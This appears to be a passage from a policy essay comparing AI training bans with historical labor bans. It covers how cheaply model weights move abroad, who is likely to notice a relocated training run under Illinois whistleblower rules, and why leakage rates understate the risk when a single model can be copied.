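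A trained model is far easier to move than the hardware that produced it. A fast connection, at 10 gigabits a second, can copy a one-terabyte model to another continent in under 15 minutes. The recipient still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. In the cost comparison that firms faced in the labor cases, the cost of moving would therefore be close to zero. The remote-access rule also removed a short-lived American export control on the model itself, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The government had never enforced that control.

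Labor inspectors often learned of violations from people who lost money because of them, such as union members in men's clothing factories. Nobody loses wages when a company moves a training run to another data center. The people most likely to notice are the developer's own engineers, many of whom own shares in the company. Illinois forbids developers to punish employees who report dangers, but the bill protects only employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents. A contractor's staff would have to rely on other laws.

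The harm from AI also falls on different people than the harm from banned labor. When football stitching moved back into village homes, the children who stitched there bore most of the harm, and buyers in Europe were no worse off. If a model helped someone design a weapon, the weapon could injure people in the country that had banned the model, wherever the developer had trained it.

For the same reason, a leakage rate can be misleading for AI. If a ban stops ten companies from training a dangerous kind of model and one of them trains it abroad, the leakage rate is 10 percent. In sewing or stitching, that would mean nine tenths of the practice had ended. But if the remaining company publishes its model, or somebody steals it, the other nine can have copies within a day.
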